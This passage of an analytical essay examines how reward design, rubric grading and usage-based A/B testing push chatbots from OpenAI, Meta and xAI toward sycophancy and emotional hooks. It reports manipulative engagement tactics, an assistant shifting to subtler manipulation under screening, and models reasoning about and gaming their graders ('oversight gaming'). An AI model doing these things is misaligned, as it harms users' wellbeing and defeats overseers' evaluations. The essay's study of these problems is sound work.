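| Makes room for other people | +2 | No | Yes |
| Claims a bond that nobody else can offer | −4 | Yes | No |
| Holds something back to prompt a return | −3 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **−4** | **7** |

Developers usually combine several signals. If each rubric point adds w to the reward, A's lead over B is 0.41 − 11w, so B wins once w is above about 0.04. At w = 0.1, A trails by about 0.69. In the solution for training with a drift penalty, this gap halves the odds of a reply like A relative to one like B when β is 1, and cuts them to about a thousandth when β is 0.1. A rule can therefore remove a clingy habit that the model picked up from human writing, whereas a reward of zero would leave the habit in place.

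The best argument for principle-based grading is that the grader gains nothing from the user's return and isn't flattered by praise aimed at the user. Most importantly, a written rule can still lower the score of a response with a hook to bring the user back, even when the user and a paid rater would both favour it and it would raise retention.

Whoever writes the rubric may have a stake in how much people use the product, even if the grader doesn't. A company that profits from use could reward engaging replies, as Meta did when it told annotators to choose the more engaging one. Whether a rubric protects users depends on its content, but publishing it at least lets outsiders check a product against it.

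### What a grader can miss

The calculation assumed that the grader always recognises what is wrong with reply A. Suppose it does so only a fraction d of the time, and otherwise gives A the same score as B. With w at 0.1, A's average lead is then 0.41 − 1.1d, which is positive when d is below about 37%. Training also produces many versions of the same hook, and the versions the grader is least likely to notice keep the most reward.

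A rubric can easily miss a hook. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 to discourage emotional reliance, it published a model answer to a user who preferred talking to ChatGPT over talking to people. The answer praises human company and tells the user that they deserve connection with others, but Platformer pointed out that it closes by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT easier or better than talking to people. That question invites both another message and a compliment. If reply B ended with the same question, the rubric above would still give it 7 points, because no criterion mentions closing questions. Any reward for approval or continued conversation would then decide between the versions with and without the question.

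A lonely person often needs to be asked a question, so a criterion against closing questions would penalize some good responses. Whether this question is a hook to keep the person talking depends partly on what happened last night, and a grader that reads one transcript doesn't have that information. The same problem arises with the woman who has every email checked, because each check complies with the rules on its own.

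Developers have begun to look for warning signs across conversations, though so far for dangers other than dependence. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on self-harm and violence with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. A similar safeguard could count nightly requests for reassurance, but the company would have to keep a record of how dependent each user seems, which some users would reasonably dislike.

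A grading model has usually gone through preference training itself, so it may score warm, reassuring replies highly for the same reasons that raters do. The rule counters this tendency but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's preference model was roughly neutral towards disempowering replies. When GPT-4o-mini screened the training data in the simulated booking task, the assistant switched to a subtler form of manipulation.

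Rubrics can also introduce new errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, explains that longer answers have more opportunities to meet a rubric's positive criteria, whether or not they are more useful. On HealthBench, its rubric-based test of medical answers, OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A model trained on such a rubric without a length penalty would learn to pad its answers.

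Capable models may also reason about the grader. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" to mean acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. It found cases of both in GPT-6 Astra. Those cases aren't specifically about emotional reliance, but a model that can tell when a grader is looking for clinginess could avoid it mainly then.

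Even a perfect grader supplies only one part of the reward. In reply A, fit with the Model Spec conflicts with users' approval. OpenAI rewards both, so their relative weights determine which prevails. OpenAI believes its withdrawn GPT-4o update became sycophantic after new signals weakened the main reward. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout, but OpenAI says no test before launch tracked it.

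### Sycophancy and reliance in OpenAI's tests

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was OpenAI's first major model after that failure. On a fixed set of messages likely to draw sycophantic replies, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users.

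The traffic figures are more convincing because they come from a random sample of replies, not from prompts that OpenAI selected. They are still preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't state whether the same grader produced these scores and supplied the reward. If so, part of the gain could come from the model learning which flaws the grader misses.

Emotional reliance turned out to be a separate problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test in which a model checks replies against OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence on, or attachment to, ChatGPT. The scores below are the shares of replies that complied.

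| Published | Previous model | Score | New model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.961 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The same August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 in October and 0.688 in November because OpenAI keeps changing its tests. In the first two rows, the tests grade a final reply to a fixed conversation. In the last row, they grade every message in a conversation with a simulated user who tries to make the model fail.

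After the large jump in October, both later releases slipped. The share of failing replies rose from 1.4% to 5.5% in the second row and from 1.1% to 3.9% in the third. If failures were independent, a 20-reply conversation would contain at least one failure about 20% of the time at the lower August 2026 rate (1.1%) and 55% at the higher (3.9%).

It is uncertain whether either decline matters in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) also reports a possible rise in bad replies on real traffic, but with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference on reliance was not statistically significant, and experiments with real users found no increase. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor. A warmer manner may have lowered its reliance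 score, as the trial of relationship-seeking models would suggest, but several things changed at once.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category and better on the test of emotional reliance among teenagers.

### Tests by outsiders

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest independent evaluation in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts.

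The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but they did worse when the user presented the problem as a task, for example by asking for a story that resembled their own suicide or for help with farewell notes.

Models now often urge the user to seek help and supply the troubling material in the same reply. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes this as an improvement on older systems, which were more likely to supply the material without expressing concern. A rubric that adds up points could encourage such replies, because points for recommending help offset points lost for supplying the material, though Transluce's results don't show that this is the cause.

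These tests are about crises, and most compulsive use would not look like a crisis. However, Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test written with more than 80 licensed experts that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships, where a habit of seeking reassurance is more likely to begin.

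Transluce could access the older models only through the developer interface, because their makers had removed them from the consumer apps. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) partly fills that gap by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface itself. GPT-5 was less sycophantic there and reinforced delusions less, but updated models still behaved badly at substantial rates. The paper also found large differences between the app and the developer interface, so scores from one don't reliably carry over to the other.

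Claude's record is also mixed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic used a classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in the conversations that Claude users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, but a change in who sends feedback could explain it.

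### How much the rules explain

A published principle does little by itself. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update while its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and Cheng and colleagues found that leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A principle can affect a model's behavior when developers also grade responses against it and give that grade enough weight in training.

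OpenAI's October 2025 update is the best available evidence that targeted standards work. Over seven weeks, compliance rose by 47 percentage points on emotional reliance and by 65 on delusions and mania. None of the eleven other safety categories rose by more than 13 points, and one fell slightly. Compliance on harassment rose only from 65.3% to 70.6%, despite having plenty of room to improve. Accuracy on a test of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. A generally more capable model would not produce that pattern, so OpenAI's work on these two problems probably caused most of the gain.

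Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI consulted over 170 mental health experts, and that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and the desired response to it. OpenAI has described using a sycophancy score as a reward, but the addendum doesn't explain how OpenAI used the reliance policy in training. The policy may have served as a reward, a guide for writing example replies, or both.

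The jump is also large partly because OpenAI built the test around cases that existing models handled badly. Almost any change to a model will improve its results on examples chosen for its failures. The Stanford researchers who replayed the chat logs of people with delusions saw a similar effect when they reran GPT-4o on conversations that mostly came from GPT-4o. It behaved much better than in the originals, which the researchers expected because they had selected harmful conversations.

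Differences between companies suggest the same conclusion as the October update. In a study of simulated conversations with a delusional user, reported by 404 Media, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest of five models and became more cautious as the conversations went on. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, also recent models, did worst. Newer and more capable models are therefore not automatically safer, and the developer's choices make a difference. The comparison can't separate the effect of written principles from the effects of training data, system instructions or the weight each company gives to users' approval.

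GPT-5's results are a reason not to expect too much from any single rule. Its training included a sycophancy score, and sycophancy fell by more than two thirds, yet in August the model still failed about half of the hard cases on emotional reliance. A reply can be frank about a user's business plan and still encourage them to treat the assistant as their only friend. Each way of hooking users seems to need its own criterion, and someone has to recognise the problem before they can write one.

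All of these tests grade replies, not their effects on the people who read them. To find out whether a reliance rule reduces compulsive use, a developer could train two versions of one model, with and without the rule in the reward, and randomly assign users to one of them. A few months later, the developer would measure how many people in each group still want a binding limit on their own use.

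## Choosing between models by how much people use them

OpenAI and Meta already give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users before a release. Their published accounts of these A/B tests describe comparing how much people like and use each version, not how many people want a limit on their own use. Retention can therefore shape an assistant even if no reward in its training includes it. The process has four steps:

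1. Developers train several versions of a model, which differ in their data, their reward weights or by chance.
2. They run an A/B test to see how much people use each version.
3. They release the version that people use most.
4. They build the next set of versions from that one and test again.

Releasing whichever version of a model people use most is like breeding only from the cows that give the most milk. The farmer doesn't need to know which genes are responsible, and the herd's temperament may change along with its milk. Developers likewise don't need to know why people use a version more, and they may also select for traits they never examined.

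### How far selection can move a trait

Suppose the versions in each round vary at random and their levels of use follow a normal distribution. The better of two versions is then on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.42 above it. Call this lead i. If another trait, such as how often the model flatters people, has a correlation of ρ with use across versions, its average shift is

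shift per round = ρ · i

measured in standard deviations of the trait. With ρ at 0.3, flattery would account for only 9% of the variation in use between versions, but the shifts add up.

| Versions per round | Winner's lead in use (i) | Shift in flattery per round | Shift after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 4.3 |

After ten rounds of choosing the best of eight versions, a typical version would flatter users to a degree found in only about one in 100,000 of the original versions.

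This calculation assumes that developers choose models only by how much people use them, measure use exactly, and pass on all of the winner's traits to the next versions. Real selection is weaker. For example, if half of the variation in measured use is noise, the shift falls by about 30%. The calculation also assumes that each round produces as much new variation as the first and that the correlation stays the same. But flattery might bring people back only up to a point and then drive them away, in which case selection would stop increasing it.

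Training can also counteract selection. Suppose 5% of a model's replies are cliffhangers, which hold back advice until the next day, and this share has a standard deviation of one percentage point between versions. If ρ is 0.3, choosing the best of eight versions adds about 0.43 points per round. If raters dislike cliffhangers enough for training to remove half a point per round, cliffhangers still become rarer. Training doesn't counteract selection for a habit that raters are indifferent to, such as a closing question they prefer exactly half the time.

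Picking one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information, whereas training can draw on many thousands of ratings. Selection can therefore favour a way of keeping users coming back that training or chance has already produced, but it can't create an elaborate one. It also depends on consequences that single-reply training leaves out, because the test covers everything people do with a model while the test runs. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a similar outer loop was enough to undo the protection of a short training horizon.

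### Meta's fifteen versions

*CharacterFlywheel* gives the most detailed public account of this process in a chatbot. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters between January 2024 and April 2025. They tested the first seven mainly inside the company and released the other eight to the public after the launch in July 2024. They trained the model to optimise single replies, using paid annotators' rankings of how engaging the replies were.

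The stated goal was to increase engagement, which the developers could not optimise directly. They compare their method to climbing a landscape of unknown shape. The reward model estimates which direction is uphill, training a new version is a step that way, and an A/B test shows whether engagement has risen.

Tests typically ran for seven days, with 10% of traffic getting the new version and another 10% getting the current one. "Breadth" is the average share of days on which people used the characters. "Depth" is the average amount of use among people who used them. Breadth is in effect a one-week retention measure, since it rises when people come back on more days.

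| Version | Release | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) |
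| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight releases improved both measures, but their detailed results show only six, because V8 fell slightly on breadth and V12 fell on depth. Both gains were statistically significant in four releases. If each test compared a version with its immediate predecessor and the gains lasted, they would compound to a total of about 21% for breadth and 74% for depth. These totals are much larger than the fractions of a percent that recommender teams count as successes, although a young product has more room to improve.

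Some of the gains had little to do with how the characters talked. V9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by about 1.7%, essentially that version's whole gain. In V10 the characters began sending pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of that version's improvement.

The team also used A/B tests to choose training methods. Drawing training prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of older ones, raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. Switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.52%. Choices like these carry over to later versions, so the effects of selection can accumulate even when developers start each round of training from the same base model.

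#### The failure of V12

Before each release, the team checked how often its reward models scored the new version's replies above the old one's. V12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on users' conversations, above the 50% to 65% that successful versions usually won. On conversations from internal testing, it won only 43.7%. In the A/B test, depth fell and breadth barely changed. Training had produced replies that scored well with one reward model but did not make people use the product more, a clear case of Goodhart's law.

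The team then decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. But V11 and V14, two of the most successful releases, had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1% on users' conversations, so that limit may not be what matters. V12 differed from them more clearly in its poor result on internal conversations.

An A/B test can thus correct a faulty reward model, which is an advantage of testing with users. A reward based on single replies also comes to depend on usage, because whenever the two diverge, the developers adjust the reward or the training until usage rises again.

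#### Why Meta rejected direct training on user signals

The team considered training directly on predictions of users' behaviour and found four biases in the data. Users often don't give a thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and vote on the final answer instead, so a model trained on votes favours long answers over clarifying questions. Users also vote at the end of conversations, during thanks and goodbyes, which rewards flattery. The ratio of good to bad votes differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can predict votes well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. Finally, the reward model's predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user was before the reply.

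Because of these biases and the failure of V12, the team rejected direct reinforcement learning on user signals. It kept two of the signals, but only to help rank replies for the model to imitate. Users' behaviour therefore still affected the model, but more weakly, through this ranking and the A/B tests.

Another experiment suggests that a habit can become more common without being rewarded. The researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

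#### What Meta did not measure

Nie and colleagues describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being. They report results on safety, refusals, writing style, tone and how well the characters keep to their instructions, but no measure of dependence, loneliness, regret or users' well-being. They also tracked how often replies sounded preachy and treated a lower rate as an improvement, though a reply suggesting that the user log off for the night might well have counted as preachy.

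Without such measures, ρ is unknown. People may have used V14 more because it was better company, because they had become more attached to it, or both. A seven-day test would also miss any regret that took a month to develop.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In OpenAI's best-known failure, developers changed the training reward and then released the resulting model after a favourable A/B test. Most of the facts come from the company. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, developers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model. The April update changed the use of feedback, the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data.

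Each change, including the new reward based on users' votes, had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that memory made the effects worse in some cases. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal a problem that appears only when developers combine them.

The combined model generally did well in automated tests. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, which compares versions by votes, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". Users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

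*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users.

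If the four employees are right, OpenAI relied partly on retention to choose a model whose new reward signal came from votes on single replies. In its own account, OpenAI confirms that it looks at usage in such tests, but doesn't say how much users' daily return counted in this decision.

The company finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

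The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. The company undid only the latest round of selection, because undoing the one before it to reduce sycophancy would also have lost those gains.

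OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even when A/B results look good.
- Release tests will include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates will go first to users who volunteer to try them and give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

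The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward and how much from choosing HH over its rivals. According to the employees, the version that people returned to most was also conspicuously sycophantic. One case can't establish a correlation, especially one that became famous because it went wrong, but it does show that a short test with satisfied users can favour a model that the public rejects within days.

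### Daily use as a goal

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that OpenAI began measuring use systematically in early 2023. It hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial among colleagues who did not see why it mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure.

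In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it watches whether people come back each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave the New York Times the same explanation. OpenAI also wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

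Rejecting time spent as a measure of success removes one reason to prolong conversations. Return visits are probably a better sign of satisfaction, but Kuaishou justifies its retention reward in the same way, and the same objection applies. A user who asks for the same reassurance for five minutes every night counts as a success by this measure. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, but this user's sessions are too short to trigger them.

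#### What employees describe

The Wall Street Journal has reported in more detail on how OpenAI used user preferences in training GPT-4o. Its main article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), relies largely on unnamed people who worked on the model or were familiar with events. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the article.

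According to these people, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. The number of daily users also rose, which one person described as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept relying on the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

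The method rewarded single replies, and people inside OpenAI credited the resulting model with raising daily use. Chai's reward models similarly raised retention without being trained on it. If OpenAI kept the method partly because daily use grew, it was choosing its training method by usage, as Meta did with its algorithms.

Internal memos suggest that growth remained a priority after the April failure. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman called in his memo for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and for reaching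 the top of rankings like LM Arena.

OpenAI disputes the implication that it puts popularity ahead of safety. It told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly agreeable. It also said it had adjusted its training to stop feedback signals from becoming too powerful. Neither memo, as reported, includes an instruction to release whichever version people use most. Still, a team with a target for daily users has a reason to favour that version when the versions score similarly on other tests.

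#### A usage measure at xAI

Elon Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting at his company xAI, according to two people cited in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The measure records how long people spend talking with the chatbot Grok. OpenAI says it doesn't judge success by this kind of measure. The article does not show that xAI used it to choose between models, and the company did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

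The Post also obtained the instructions for Grok's AI companions and verified the source code containing those for one of them. One companion was supposed to be jealous and to expect the user's complete devotion. Another was supposed to add a fun question or a random story whenever a conversation stalled. A developer can therefore add hooks without rewarding them in training, and an A/B test on usage would help find the instructions that increase it most.

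### Release decisions since 2026

OpenAI has sometimes acted against its usage figures. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it on February 13, 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the company had credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The article also cites people who said that OpenAI officials gave the difficulty of containing the model's harms as one reason for retiring it.

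This is evidence that safety can outweigh popularity when a company chooses between models, but by then OpenAI had little usage to lose. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and they had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a menu for every new chat. OpenAI's new models also let users choose a personality, including a friendly one. Individual users therefore make some of the selection themselves, and they may choose the personality they find hardest to stop using.

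Commercial pressure continued in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the rate of subscriber cancellations remained a problem. ChatGPT passed one billion in August, as OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, the company advertised models that made fewer factual errors and were more willing to correct users when agreeing would mislead them. It also lifted the message limits on text conversations for free accounts, which is likely to raise use regardless of how the models respond.

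OpenAI now runs the tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance that it lacked in April 2025. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in roughly 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These results don't show what score would stop a release, or how much usage counts when OpenAI chooses among versions that pass.

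Investigators have asked for records that might answer this. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12, 2026, covering sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. Most of the evidence on release decisions comes from OpenAI and Meta, and other companies may decide differently.

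#### Vetoes and penalties

OpenAI's promise to block bad releases is a veto. Another option is to subtract a penalty from each version's usage score before choosing. Suppose developers can measure how dependent people become on each version, and call this h. If u is use and both have a standard deviation of 1, developers could release the version with the highest value of

u − λh

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Under the earlier assumptions, dependence stops rising when λ equals ρ, the correlation between use and dependence. The gain in use per round then falls from i to i·√(1 − ρ²). With ρ at 0.3, the company gives up less than 5% of its gain in use. With ρ at 0.8, it gives up 40%. If dependence is only loosely tied to use, preventing it from rising costs little, and if the two are closely tied, much of the growth was coming from dependence.

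The calculation assumes an accurate measure of dependence. If the measure were noisy, the penalty would have to be larger and would have greater drawbacks. A grader that reads replies can provide part of the measure, but asking people whether they want to use the assistant less would be more direct.

A veto needs no estimate of ρ, but it blocks only versions that fail. If dependence must stay below a fixed level, selection can still raise it to just below that level. If a new version must not be significantly worse than the last, small increases can accumulate. Ten releases that each raised dependence by 2%, too little for the test to detect, would together raise it by 22%. Comparing every new version with one fixed earlier version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal that rise.
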